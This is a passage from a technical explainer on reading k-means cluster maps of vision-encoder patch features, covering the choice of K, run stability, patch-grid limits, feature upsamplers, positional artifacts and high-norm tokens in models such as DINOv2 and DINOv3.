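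The person was missing from the STL-10 network's map with K = 5 but appeared with K = 10. The encoder's features distinguished the person in both cases, and k-means merged the person into a larger group when it had only five clusters. A cluster missing at one K is therefore not evidence that the features lack the distinction.

Boubekki and colleagues saw little variation between random starts, so repeating the run at K = 5 would probably not have revealed the problem. The cluster at K = 10 doesn't show that the network has a concept of a person, because clothing that differs in colour from the car could separate the patches on its own.

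K also affects comparisons between encoders. The current version of the paper gives AP@50%, the share of images with a correctly located object, for three values of K. These are the results for small transformers with 16-pixel patches.

| Encoder | VOC 2007, K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 7 | COCO20K, K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 45.5 |
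| DINO | 58.6 | 63.1 | 58.5 | 51.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 53.6 | 64.1 | 66.1 |

Both trained encoders do best at K = 5 on VOC 2007 and at K = 7 on COCO20K, while the untrained one does best at K = 3 on both. On COCO20K, DINO's lead over the untrained network is 1.8 points at K = 3 and 16.8 points at K = 7, so someone who tried only K = 3 might conclude that training hardly matters. Boubekki and colleagues chose K = 5 as the best setting overall, which is reasonable for a benchmark but is little guide to the right K for a particular photograph.

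### Agreement between runs

Comparing two runs requires a measure that ignores the numbering of the clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) does this by counting pairs of patches. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of patches in cluster i of the first run and cluster j of the second, let aᵢ and bⱼ be the cluster sizes in the two runs, and let n be the total number of patches. Write C(m) = m(m − 1)/2 for the number of pairs among m patches. Then

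ARI = (Σ C(nᵢⱼ) − E) / (½[Σ C(aᵢ) + Σ C(bⱼ)] − E), where E = Σ C(aᵢ) · Σ C(bⱼ) / C(n).

The first sum counts the pairs that share a cluster in both runs, and E is the number of such pairs expected by chance, given the cluster sizes. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In the two splits of the eleven patches, five patches are in the lower group both times, five are in the upper group both times, and one switches. So 10 + 10 = 20 pairs stay together. Each run puts 10 + 15 = 25 of the 55 pairs within clusters, so E = 25 × 25/55 = 11.4. The ARI is (20 − 11.4)/(25 − 11.4) = 0.63, although ten of the eleven patches kept their group.

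If one patch in a map of 196 moves between two clusters of equal size, the ARI is still about 0.98. The ARI can therefore stay high despite a change that matters, such as the loss of a small object, so it's worth marking the patches that switch as well as reporting the index.

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviewed the theory of what agreement between runs can reveal. If groups are well separated and each contains at least one starting centroid, the centroids tend to stay in the groups where they began. If K is too large, some group has to hold two centroids, and the random start determines which group that is. The proof covers a simple case of two well-separated, bell-shaped groups on a line. With a suitable method for choosing the starting centroids, K = 2 gives the same result with high probability, while K = 3 splits one group in about half of the runs and the other group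 in the rest.

This is a good reason to distrust a K at which the runs disagree. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) argues that choosing K by stability often finds the true number of groups, but it assumes the groups are well separated. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence when K may be too small. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with three groups, two of them close together. With K = 2, k-means merges the close pair every time, so the result is stable at the wrong K. The person missing at K = 5 may be a similar case.

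Disagreement between clustering runs tends to grow with K even in data without groups, so raw stability scores favour small values of K. One remedy that von Luxburg describes is to scramble each dimension of the features separately across the data points, cluster the scrambled data, and compare its stability with that of the real data. For patch features, this test is rather easy to pass. Scrambling destroys every relationship between dimensions, so even a smooth, curved cloud of features without separate groups could pass.

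Clusters can vary for reasons other than random starts. Yu and colleagues took their starting centroids from principal components, so restarting from the same ones would reveal little about other possible clusterings. They instead drew the starting patches from two and four times as many batches of images, and varied the batch size. With shared centroids, refitting on different images is the more important check because it tests whether the clusters depend on the particular photographs sampled.

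### Margins and merge distances

A simple measure of how firmly a patch belongs to its cluster is its margin, the distance to the second-nearest centroid minus the distance to the nearest. When the centroids of the eleven patches are 2 and 7.5, the patch at 1 has a margin of 5.5 and the patch at 5 has a margin of 0.5. In the earlier example with features 0, 2, 9 and 11, the smallest margin is 7. If many patches along a border have margins near zero, the border probably runs through a gradual change. Fading the colour of these patches would show this on the map.

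Hierarchical clustering avoids random starts, but its consistency can be misleading. With Ward's method, merging any neighbouring pair among the eleven patches adds the same amount to the within-cluster sum of squares, so the program breaks ties by an arbitrary rule. The border is the same every time because of that rule, which is unrelated to the features.

The distances at which clusters merge are more informative. Single linkage, another hierarchical method, measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members. The features 0, 2, 9 and 11 merge at distances of 2, 2 and 7, so any threshold between 2 and 7 gives two groups. The eleven patches all merge at a distance of 1, so a lower threshold leaves eleven groups, a higher one gives a single group, and none gives two. The lack of a gap is visible in these distances but not in the k-means result. Single linkage is harder to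 use on real images, because a few patches that contain both fur and grass can link two otherwise separate groups.

*INSID3* (2026), a method for segmenting an image by following an example, replaced k-means with hierarchical clustering of DINOv3 features because the right number of regions varies between images. Kang and colleagues also used hierarchical clustering, with a distance threshold of 0.5, which gave between 16 and 128 regions. A threshold lets the number of regions vary with the image, but the user still has to choose its value, which affects how fine the map is. Kang and colleagues also constrained the merging spatially, so their regions are connected partly because of the algorithm.

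### One smooth cloud

These checks assume that real groups might exist. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) give evidence that the tokens of a single image may instead form one continuous cloud. They studied a Base-size DINOv2 model with registers, which produces 256 patch tokens per image. A few principal components explained most of the variation among an image's tokens, so the tokens lie close to a set with far fewer dimensions than the 768 of the feature space. When patches were coloured by their first three components, the colours changed smoothly across the image, and the transitions often followed object outlines.

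Neighbouring patches might have similar tokens simply because the tokens encode their position. To test this, Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify a token's position. By the last layers, the positional information had shrunk to about two dimensions, which corresponded to roughly the third to fifth principal components rather than the strongest. When they removed every direction the classifier used and ran PCA again on a photograph of a rabbit, the smooth regions and the outline remained.

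The evidence suggests that position doesn't explain the smoothness, but it is limited. The test removes only the position information that a linear classifier can read, and the result is judged by eye, without measuring smoothness or gaps between tokens. An image of three components may also look smooth even if there is a gap in a fourth. If the colours change faster at the edge of the rabbit than inside it, the cloud of tokens may be thinner there, and a cluster border in the same place would reflect a real drop in density.

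### Tokens as mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose an explanation for the smoothness. A convex mixture is a weighted average whose weights are zero or more and sum to one. On their account, each token is a sum of several such mixtures, and each mixture combines reference points called archetypes:

x = Σₜ Σⱼ zₜⱼ aₜⱼ, with zₜⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zₜⱼ = 1 for each t.

Here t runs over the few groups of archetypes that the token uses, aₜⱼ is the jth archetype in group t, and zₜⱼ is its weight. A token for a rabbit might combine one mixture for the kind of animal, another for its position and a third for its depth in the scene. Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points made by adding one point from each of several sets.

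The idea fits how attention works, since each head outputs a convex mixture of value vectors, and the layer applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results. Fel and colleagues prove that the output of attention has the proposed form. But the archetypes in the proof are the value vectors of the tokens that the head attends to, which could be all the tokens in the image. It therefore doesn't follow that a few archetypes are enough. A token also contains what earlier layers and the small network in each layer have added.

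In experiments on the number of archetypes, Fel and colleagues reconstructed each image's tokens as convex mixtures of ten archetypes, which had to be mixtures of real tokens. This worked about as well as a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each token from a few entries in a large dictionary, here eight out of 32,000. But tokens in ten tight, separate clusters would also be reconstructed well, with one archetype in each cluster and all of a token's weight on the nearest. K-means is the special case in which each token has all its weight on one archetype. Distinguishing separate clusters from mixtures would require knowing how often tokens' weight is divided between archetypes.

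In another experiment, a straight line between tokens soon left the region where real tokens lie, while a path of short steps through similar tokens stayed close to it. Fel and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but a sum of convex sets is convex, so it should contain the whole straight line. The result fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups of archetypes, which Fel and colleagues allow. A path through similar tokens would also stay near the data under many other geometries. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and compatible with other explanations.

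If the hypothesis holds, a hard label discards the proportions in each mixture. A patch with a weight of 0.55 on a dog archetype and 0.45 on a grass archetype may get the same colour as one with all its weight on the dog. A hard label also merges separate properties. If tokens vary by 4 units between dog and grass and by 1 unit between near and far, the four combinations form the corners of a rectangle. The best clustering with K = 2 separates dog from grass and ignores depth. With K = 4, each corner gets its own colour, but the map doesn't show that two of the colours share "dog" and two share "near".

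Replacing labels with weights would not fully solve this, because the same set of tokens can be written as a sum in more than one way. For example, a line segment of length 2 can be the sum of two segments of length 1, or of segments of length 0.5 and 1.5. Fel and colleagues prove that one layer's tokens generally can't determine the separate mixtures, and suggest also using attention weights and earlier layers.

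### Hard clusters as a summary

A hard cluster map can still summarise features that form a cloud without gaps. Replacing each of the eleven patches with its cluster's centroid accounts for 75% of their variance with two clusters and 89% with three, even though the features don't naturally divide into two or three groups. Von Luxburg similarly points out that k-means can represent a long or irregular group only by cutting it into pieces, so it hardly matters whether it uses five pieces or seven.

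The bird test from the previous section suggests how much hard labels can preserve. Using cluster shares alone gave 66.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for the network whose features Boubekki and colleagues had clustered. But that result required 4,000 clusters, 20 for each species, so a map with five colours would preserve much less.

Hard clusters also give researchers a definite set of patches to alter when testing, for example, whether a model's output depends on the dog, even if the features vary smoothly. The researcher can run the test once on the whole cluster and once leaving its low-margin patches unchanged. If the results differ, the conclusion depends on where k-means put the border.

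## The smallest thing a cluster map can show

A cluster map can miss a small object for two reasons. The grid may be too coarse to outline it, or the object may cover so few patches that giving it its own cluster would barely reduce J. A finer grid improves the outline but does almost nothing about the second problem.

### The grid

With 14-pixel patches, a square image 224 pixels wide gives a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 locations, and one 518 pixels wide gives 37 × 37, or 1,369. ResNet50 halves its grid five times, so a 224-pixel image ends up as 7 × 7 locations, each standing for a 32-pixel square. Boubekki and colleagues used a ResNet50 with a dilated last block, so their maps are finer than those of a standard ResNet50. Dilation spreads out the points a filter samples, which lets the block keep its grid instead of halving it.

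Objects rarely line up with the grid. Suppose a square object is w patches wide and its edges run through the middle of patches. If the half-covered patches join the background, the cluster loses half a patch on each side and is only w − 1 patches wide, so

IoU = ((w − 1)/w)².

The IoU is 0.25 for w = 2, 0.56 for w = 4 and 0.84 for w = 12. With 14-pixel patches, these objects are 28, 56 and 168 pixels wide. The IoU exceeds 0.5, the threshold for AP@50%, only when the object is more than 3.4 patches wide, or about 48 pixels.

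If the half-covered patches are counted as part of the object instead, the IoU is (w/(w + 1))², which gives 0.44, 0.64 and 0.85. If the object moves by half a patch so that its edges match the grid, the IoU can reach 1. A low score for a small object may therefore reflect only where the object fell on the grid.

The token of a patch with both fur and grass need not lie halfway between a fur token and a grass token, because the network is not linear. It may be more similar to the tokens of other edges than to either. With a large K, mixed patches can form their own cluster, which appears on the map as a thin outline and is easy to mistake for a part of the object. A wire 7 pixels thick never fills a 14-pixel patch, so every patch along it is mixed.

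A location's vector also carries information from outside its square, through attention in a transformer and through successive filters in a CNN. *FeatUp* (Fu, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) attributes ResNet50's imprecise localisation to its large receptive fields, the areas of the image that affect each location's vector. The vector for a patch of pure grass beside the dog may contain enough information about the dog to join the dog's cluster, so the boundary error can be larger than half a patch.

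The patch grid probably limits the detail in the map more than the detail in the features. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as almost certain that a patch's vector encodes detail from within the patch, and cites work that reconstructs images from such vectors. A map with one label per patch can't show this detail.

### When a small object loses its cluster

In Ward's method, merging clusters of n₁ and n₂ patches increases the total squared error by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times the squared distance between their centroids. The same formula shows when k-means fails to give a small object its own cluster. Suppose a bird covers 3 of 256 patches, and the other 253 show a field whose left and right halves differ slightly in lighting. Let D be the distance from the bird's centroid to that of either half, and h the distance between the centroids of the two halves.

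With K = 2, one solution keeps the bird separate and merges the two halves of the field, which have 126 and 127 patches. This merge adds 126 × 127/253 × h², or 63.2h², to J. The other solution keeps the halves separate and merges the bird with one of them, which adds 3 × 127/130 × D², or 2.93D². The second solution has the lower J when h is more than √(2.93/63.2) × D, or 0.22D. The bird therefore has no cluster of its own once the two halves of the field differ from each other by about a fifth as much as the bird differs from them.

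A large object is much less likely to be merged with its background. For the dog that filled 60 of 196 patches, the two halves of the lawn would have to differ by 0.97D before the clustering grouped the dog with one of them.

For a small object that covers n of the image's N patches, the threshold is roughly 2√(n/N), so it depends only on the object's share of the image. Enlarging the image to 518 pixels gives the bird about 16 patches out of 1,369, but the threshold is still 0.22.

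Adding clusters separates a small object only if no other split would reduce J by more. With K = 3, the third cluster could come from splitting one half of the field again instead of separating the bird. If the two parts of that half are q apart, splitting them reduces J by 63 × 64/127 × q², or 31.7q², so the bird still has no cluster of its own if q is more than 0.30D. A varied background can therefore use up many clusters before a small object gets one.

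### Larger inputs and overlapping patches

The simplest way to get a finer grid is to enlarge the photograph before encoding it. An object 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image becomes 65 pixels wide, or 4.6 patches, at 518 pixels. Losing half a patch on each side then leaves an IoU of 0.61 instead of 0.25. But the larger image has 5.3 times as many patches, and attention compares about 29 times as many pairs.

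The features may also get worse at image sizes the encoder was not trained on. Oquab and colleagues ended DINOv2's training with a short phase on 518-pixel images, so that size is fairly safe for DINOv2 but not necessarily for other models.

In *LoftUp*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to measure how image size affects a small DINOv2 model. The table gives the mIoU on COCO-Stuff and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. The last two rows add LoftUp, a learned method for making the grid finer, described in the section on upsamplers below.

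| Image size in pixels | Upsampler | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | None | 51.2 | 36.5 |
| 448 | None | 55.4 | 50.3 |
| 896 | None | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| 224 | LoftUp | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| 448 | LoftUp | 62.3 | 61.2 |

Larger images helped on both datasets, and far more on the street scenes. Fu and colleagues found that larger images instead lowered the mIoU of a small vision transformer on COCO-Stuff, from 40.7 to 36.4. However, they trained their probe on the features of normal-sized images and applied it unchanged to those of the larger ones, so any shift in the features lowered the score. Huang and colleagues trained their probe on the features under test, which lets it adapt.

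Enlarging an image can both add detail and change the features, so fitting new centroids at the new size is safer than reusing centroids from smaller images.

Overlapping the patches, as *Deep ViT Features* did, gives a finer grid without enlarging the image. If the patch window moves by 7 pixels instead of 14, a 224-pixel image gives (224 − 14)/7 + 1 = 31 locations on a side, or 961 in total. The user has to interpolate the position embeddings to fit the new grid, and the encoder has to process nearly four times as many tokens.

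Overlapping patches let the border fall in finer steps, but each vector still describes a 14-pixel square, which the thin wire never fills. In tests by Fu and colleagues, overlapping patches left the mIoU almost unchanged, at 40.5, but more than doubled the error in estimating depth. They attribute such distortion to patches staying the same size while the grid gets finer.

### Shallower layers, second rounds and crops

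For a 224-pixel image, the four blocks of a standard ResNet50 produce grids with 56, 28, 14 and 7 locations on a side, so including a shallower block in NAVE gives a finer map. Boubekki and colleagues mapped a photograph of a woodpecker, and the scene was easier to recognise with blocks 2 to 4 than with blocks 3 and 4. But the finer borders follow edges in the image, which may mark only a change of colour. A transformer's grid is the same at every layer, so including shallower layers does not make its map finer.

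Running k-means again on the patches of a single cluster can help with small objects in either kind of network. In the field example, that cluster might contain the bird and the half of the field it merged with, 130 patches in all. With K = 2, the bird now separates unless the two parts of that half differ by more than 0.30D. Variation in the rest of the image no longer matters, but the bird's outline is no finer than before.

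Cropping the photograph and enlarging the crop to the encoder's full input size addresses both limits. If the crop covers a quarter of the photograph, the bird is twice as wide in patches and covers 12 of the 256, which raises the threshold from 0.22 to 0.42. But the encoder no longer receives the bird's surroundings, and its features for the bird may depend on them.

### Learned upsamplers

An upsampler estimates a feature vector for every pixel from the vectors on the coarse grid. Bilinear interpolation averages the four nearest patch vectors according to distance, which turns each border into a gradual ramp. Joint bilateral upsampling, a method from 2007, also uses the colours of the photograph. It computes the vector at pixel p as

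F(p) = (1/Z) Σ_q exp(−‖p − q‖²/2σₛ²) exp(−‖I(p) − I(q)‖²/2σᵣ²) f(q).

Here q runs over the nearby patches, f(q) is the vector of patch q, and I is colour. The constants σₛ and σᵣ set how quickly the weights fall with distance and with difference in colour, and Z makes the weights sum to one.

Suppose a pixel lies midway between a dog patch and a lawn patch, and its colour differs by 0.1 from the dog patch and by 0.5 from the lawn patch. With σᵣ = 0.2, the colour factors are 0.88 and 0.04, so the dog patch contributes 95% of the weight in the pixel's vector. On the other side of the colour edge the proportions reverse, so the border is sharp.

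Fu and colleagues applied this idea to dense features in 2024. Their method, FeatUp, computes coarse feature maps for slightly altered copies of a photograph, such as zoomed, padded or flipped ones. It then fits one fine map that reproduces all the coarse maps when it is altered in the same ways and blurred. Because small shifts move the patch boundaries relative to the object, the copies contain some information about where the object's border lies within a patch.

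One version of FeatUp is a stack of bilateral filters with a learned measure of colour similarity. The other trains a small network on each photograph to compute a feature vector from a pixel's position and colour. On COCO-Stuff, the original grid had an mIoU of 40.7, bilinear interpolation 42.4, the filters 43.4 and the per-image network 47.4. Huang and colleagues could not reproduce the per-image network's gain with DINOv2. In their test, the network scored 51.1, compared with 51.2 for the original grid, and took 54 seconds per image.

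LoftUp, Huang and colleagues' own method, uses attention. Each pixel's position and colour form a query, and the patch vectors supply the keys and values, so a pixel can use patches from anywhere in the image. No true pixel-level features exist to train on, so the researchers constructed targets. They enlarged the features by interpolation, outlined regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate segmentation network, and moved each vector 80% of the way to its region's mean. In a second stage, they trained LoftUp on its own output from enlarged crops, again refined with SAM's masks.

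Bilinear interpolation from 224-pixel images scored 56.2 on COCO-Stuff and 44.8 on Cityscapes, about 5 and 8 points below LoftUp. But on Cityscapes, simply using 896-pixel images scored higher than LoftUp at 224 pixels.

AnyUp works with a new encoder without retraining. It averages the original vectors of nearby patches, using attention weights computed from the photograph and from local patterns in the features. With a small DINOv2 model and 448-pixel images, Wimmer and colleagues measured an mIoU of 62.2 on COCO-Stuff, compared with 59.5 for bilinear interpolation.

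They also applied probes trained on the original DINOv2 features to the upsampled ones. On ADE20K, a benchmark of varied scenes, AnyUp scored 40.8, bilinear interpolation 39.7 and LoftUp 4.3. Wimmer and colleagues attribute LoftUp's low score to its training, which matches the similarities between vectors rather than the vectors themselves. Clustering LoftUp features from scratch might still produce sensible groups, but assigning those features to centroids fitted on the original patches would probably fail.

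*Upsample Anything* (Seo, Hamilton and Kim, 2025) uses no training set. It shrinks the photograph to the size of the patch grid and fits a stretched Gaussian kernel at each location, so that the kernels reconstruct the original from the small version. It then applies the same kernels to the patch vectors. On COCO, this gave an mIoU of 61.4, compared with 60.4 for bilinear interpolation.

Seo and colleagues also question how much upsamplers help with segmentation. When they trained the probes for 100 epochs instead of the usual 10, the gains over bilinear interpolation became modest. On Cityscapes, LoftUp, AnyUp, FeatUp and their own method all scored within 0.03 points of bilinear interpolation's 57.90. Some of the larger gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from undertrained probes.

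Later comparisons support this for the older methods but not for the newest. *NAF* (Chambon, Couairon and colleagues, 2025) tested upsamplers on DINOv3 features. Bicubic interpolation, which is slightly sharper than bilinear, averaged 65.7 over four datasets, ahead of FeatUp at 65.0 and AnyUp at 64.6. The paper's own method, NAF, averaged 66.7. *AnchorUp* (Horikawa, Toida and colleagues, 2026) retrained several upsamplers and compared them on seven encoders. On Cityscapes, AnyUp and bilinear interpolation both averaged 56.8, while NAF averaged 60.6 and AnchorUp 60.8.

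All these scores come from trained probes, which can perform well despite defects that would affect k-means, so a test that compares vectors directly is a better guide for cluster maps. Chambon and colleagues ran such a test on video, passing object labels from frame to frame by feature similarity. For DINOv2 with registers, the score rose from 64.4 with bilinear interpolation to 69.6 with AnyUp and 69.5 with NAF. For DINOv3, AnyUp lowered the score from 70.0 to 65.9, and NAF raised it only to 70.6.

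Horikawa and colleagues suggest that interpolation works well for DINOv3 because Gram anchoring makes its features vary coherently from patch to patch. Bilinear interpolation may be enough for a DINOv3 cluster map.

Clustering after upsampling can put a false outline around an object, because interpolation creates vectors at the border that belong to neither side. Suppose the dog's centroid is at 0, the sky's is at 10 and a fence's is at 5. Between a dog patch and a sky patch, the interpolated values run from 0 to 10, and those between 2.5 and 7.5 are nearest to the fence. With 14-pixel patches, the dog gets a fence-coloured outline about 7 pixels wide.

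The user can avoid this by clustering the original patches first, then upsampling the cluster labels, with one channel per cluster. In a similar experiment, Seo and colleagues upsampled a probe's class probabilities instead of its input features. This raised the mIoU on COCO from 61.4 to 63.4 but lowered it on Cityscapes from 57.9 to 56.4.

### Edges from the encoder or from the photograph

The main objection to upsampling is that the sharp edges may come from the photograph that guides it rather than from the encoder under study. NAF and Upsample Anything compute their weights from the photograph alone, so two encoders with the same grid get identical weights. AnyUp can also use the encoder's features, but when Wimmer and colleagues calculated the weights without them, its mIoU fell only from 62.16 to 61.97. It kept 93% of its gain over bilinear interpolation, so matching positions and colours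 accounts for most of the improvement.

AnchorUp adds a learned, image-guided correction to ordinary interpolation, which makes the guide's contribution easier to see. Horikawa and colleagues found that the correction was nearly flat inside objects and concentrated along their outlines. It was stronger than the interpolation for patterns that repeat every 3 to 17 pixels. Their DINOv3 model used patches 16 pixels wide, so these patterns are mostly finer than a patch.

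Edges can come from another model too. LoftUp's training targets contain SAM's outlines. Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026) guide the upsampling in *PixelUp* with features from a second network, a DINOv3 CNN. They report that earlier upsamplers let texture leak across borders where the object and background look alike, and that their method gives cleaner outlines. But if someone uses PixelUp to explain a different encoder, a clean outline may reflect what the DINOv3 network distinguishes.

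The objection applies more to a border's position than to its existence. NAF, AnyUp, Upsample Anything and PixelUp all output weighted averages of nearby patch vectors. If those vectors are identical, their average is the same whatever the weights, so no guide could separate a dog from a lawn if the encoder gave both the same vectors. The guide sets where the border runs between patches that already differ, though k-means can turn even a tiny difference into a visible border. LoftUp and FeatUp's per-image network can compute new vectors from pixel colours, so they could produce a border even where the encoder's vectors are identical.

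Fu and colleagues offer some evidence that upsampled features describe the model better. They made class activation maps, which are heatmaps computed from the features and the classifier's weights, and measured how well these picked out the pixels that affect the classification. The average drop score, where lower is better, was 10.7 for the original grid, 10.2 for bilinear interpolation and 8.8 for the per-image network. But ImageNet's labels mostly name objects, so copying an object's outline from the photograph would probably also improve this score.

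Even if the upsampled features average back to the original patch vectors, the detail within each patch may have come from the photograph. If a patch has the value 5, its left half could be 0 and its right half 10, or its top half 0 and its bottom half 10. Both average to 5, and an upsampler could use the photograph to choose between them.

A more direct test is to change the guide without changing the encoder's input. The user computes the features from the original photograph, then gives the upsampler a copy of the photograph shifted by 5 pixels. If the border also moves by about 5 pixels, its exact position comes from the guide, because the encoder's features did not change. For NAF, this result is almost certain.

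Even then, the original border may be in the right place, because the encoder's features may change at the edge in the photograph. To check, the user needs a reference made without a guide. One way to make it is to run the encoder on copies of the photograph shifted by a few pixels, assign the patches to the same centroids each time, and shift the labels back. The border lies where pixels get each of two labels about equally often. If each patch takes the label of whichever side covers more of it, this method recovers a straight edge exactly. Using shifts of 0 and 7 pixels horizontally and vertically takes four runs, and covering every position of a 14-pixel patch takes 196.

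Horikawa and colleagues used another unguided reference, the features that the encoder produces at a higher resolution. On 200 street photographs, they calculated which blend of interpolation and guided prediction came closest to these features. The best blend was 55% of the way from interpolation to the guided prediction, so on average the guide moved the features closer to the encoder's own. A guided outline is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it can be wrong for a particular object.

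Comparing an upsampled map with the reference is most useful where colour borders don't match object borders, such as at a shadow across the dog's flank or where a brown dog stands against a brown fence. If the upsampled border follows the shadow and the reference doesn't, that part of the outline comes from the photograph.

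## Clusters caused by position in the image or by artifact tokens

A cluster can mark a position in the image. For example, a strip along the bottom of the dog photograph might get its own colour on a cluster map. That strip could be the grass nearest the camera, but if the same colour also runs along the bottom of photographs of a bathroom and the night sky, the cluster marks the bottom of the frame.

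Yu and colleagues use the term "positional effect" for features clustering by their absolute position in the image, consistently across images. This differs from locality bias, in which patches attend mainly to their neighbours, wherever they are in the image. A map of a single photograph isn't enough to distinguish the positional effect from clustering by content, because patches in the same corner usually also show the same thing.

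### Measuring the positional effect

The protocol of Yu and colleagues uses shared centroids and gives each cluster the colour of its matched label class. A cluster that stays in the same corner whatever the photographs show is then easy to spot when maps of unrelated photographs are placed side by side.

A few examples could be misleading, so they also compute an average map over the whole test set. At each pixel, they blend the class colours in proportion to each class's average probability there. If the clusters were independent of position, every pixel would get the same blend. A cluster that depends on position produces a region of its own colour.

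The protocol also gives a number, the normalised mutual information (NMI) between position and cluster. Let p(x, c) be the share of all pixels in the dataset that lie at position x and belong to cluster c, and let p(x) and p(c) be the shares for the position and the cluster alone. Then

NMI = I/H, where I = Σₓ Σ_c p(x, c) log[p(x, c)/(p(x) p(c))] and H = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c).

H is the uncertainty about a pixel's cluster, and I is how much of it disappears once we know the pixel's position.

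Suppose each image has four cells, two upper and two lower, and there are two clusters, orange and blue. If orange always fills the upper cells and blue the lower ones, p(x, c) is 1/4 for each cell and its colour, p(x) is 1/4 and p(c) is 1/2. Each of the four terms is ¼ log₂ 2, so I is 1 bit. H is also 1 bit, so the NMI is 1. If orange is equally common in every cell, all the logarithms are zero, so the NMI is 0. If orange fills each upper cell in three quarters of the images and each lower cell in one quarter, the NMI is 0.19.

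That last case could also describe a perfect labelling of outdoor scenes, with the sky in orange and the ground in blue. In real photographs, the sky is usually at the top, the ground at the bottom and people near the centre, so an NMI above zero doesn't prove there is a fault in the features. Yu and colleagues compute the NMI of the human labels as a baseline and look at how far the clusters exceed it. They chose COCO-Stuff as their main dataset because its labels depend less on position than those of other common benchmarks, such as the street scenes of Cityscapes.

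The NMI has to be computed over many images. In a single image, each position has exactly one cluster, so position fully determines the cluster and the NMI is 1 for any map with at least two clusters.

### Results for ten models

The keys of all the models that Yu and colleagues compared had a higher NMI than the labels, but the difference was much smaller for DINO than for the models that learn by predicting masked patches. The effect was confined to early layers in DINO's keys, emerged around layer 5 in MAE's, and was present throughout in DINOv3's.

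Tokens were less affected than keys, with DINOv3 as the main exception. In DINOv3-Large, the top and bottom of the image formed clusters that were matched to the labels "ceiling" and "floor", regardless of what the image showed there. Parts of the left and right edges formed another cluster. DINOv3-Base had a weaker version of this effect, only along the bottom.

This is surprising because DINOv3 has no learned vector for each grid position. It uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that their dot product reflects the relative position of two patches. Yu and colleagues expected RoPE to produce locality bias instead. One possible explanation is that a patch at the bottom edge has no neighbours below it, so relative positions can still indicate where the frame ends. That would fit where the artifacts appear, but nobody has shown that it causes them.

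In iBOT, a cluster matched to vehicles kept appearing in the lower centre of unrelated images, although its borders tended to follow real objects. DINOv2-Large had clusters tied to fixed regions of the image. The version with registers had far fewer of these clusters, but its maps were noisier. The tokens of DINOv2 and CLIP also produced block-shaped patterns.

Across all models, layers and feature types, a stronger positional effect went with a lower mIoU (correlation −0.59). Part of this correlation follows from how mIoU is measured, since any dependence on position beyond that of the labels counts as a segmentation error. Yu and colleagues suspect that the positional effect explains why DINOv3-Large scores below DINOv3-Base, but they say they can't rule out other causes, such as clusters that divide the scene differently from the labels.

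The block patterns more likely come from the position embeddings. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) compared DINOv2's features for a photograph of a cat with its features for an input of all zeros, and the artifacts looked much alike. Since the all-zero input has no content, image content probably doesn't cause them. The patterns were smooth in shallow layers and fine-grained in deep ones. CLIP and DeiT-III, a transformer trained with class labels, also had visible artifacts.

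### Images with no up or down

Another way to deal with the baseline is to use images that have none. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) used 100 electron microscope images of materials, which on average look the same everywhere and have no preferred direction. They trained linear probes to predict a patch's position from left to right, top to bottom, diagonally and outwards from the centre. They trained each probe on about 2.5% of the patches and tested it on others.

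The probes explained at least 80% of the variation in position for a small DINOv2 model. Some feature channels were almost pure ramps across the image, regardless of its content. Pawlowsky and colleagues found positional bias in every DINO model they tested and in MAE, but much less in CLIP and in transformers trained with labels.

This can be consistent with the artifacts that *Denoising Vision Transformers* found in CLIP and DeiT-III, because the two methods detect different things. A fine checkerboard that is the same in every image depends entirely on position, but it reveals little about whether a patch is on the left or the right. A probe for ramps could therefore miss a pattern that a cluster map would show as blocks.

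The evidence on DINOv2 also varies with the method. *INSID3* compared one chosen point with every patch of another image and found many matches at the same coordinates in DINOv3, but few in DINOv2. Removing the positional directions improved point matching substantially in DINOv3, but by at most 0.3 percentage points in DINOv2. As with class information, a probe can use a direction that hardly affects k-means, so a successful position probe is weak evidence that the clusters follow position.

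### High-norm tokens

Some clusters come from a few patch tokens whose feature vectors have a much larger norm (length) than the rest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes these tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. Most of the model's tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, and these outliers' norms were typically about ten times as large as the others'. The outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the Large, Huge and giant sizes of DINOv2 had them.

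The outliers appeared mostly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained separate linear probes on outlier and ordinary tokens to compare the information they contain. The probes predicted a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, compared with 22.8% from an outlier. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. But they identified the model of an aircraft from a single outlier in 79.1% of photographs, compared with 17.1% from a single ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image.

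Such tokens can determine how k-means divides an image. Suppose 6 of 256 tokens have a norm of 500 and point in the same direction, and the other 250 have a norm of 50. The centroids of the two groups are at least 450 apart, so giving the outliers their own cluster reduces J by at least 6 × 250/256 × 450², or nearly 1.2 million. No division of the other tokens could reduce J by more than 250 × 50², or 625,000. With K = 2, Euclidean k-means would therefore put six patches of sky in one cluster and everything else, including the dog and the lawn, in the other.

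Scaling the tokens to length one removes the difference in norm but not the difference in direction. The outliers can still form a cluster if they are more similar to each other than to the patches around them.

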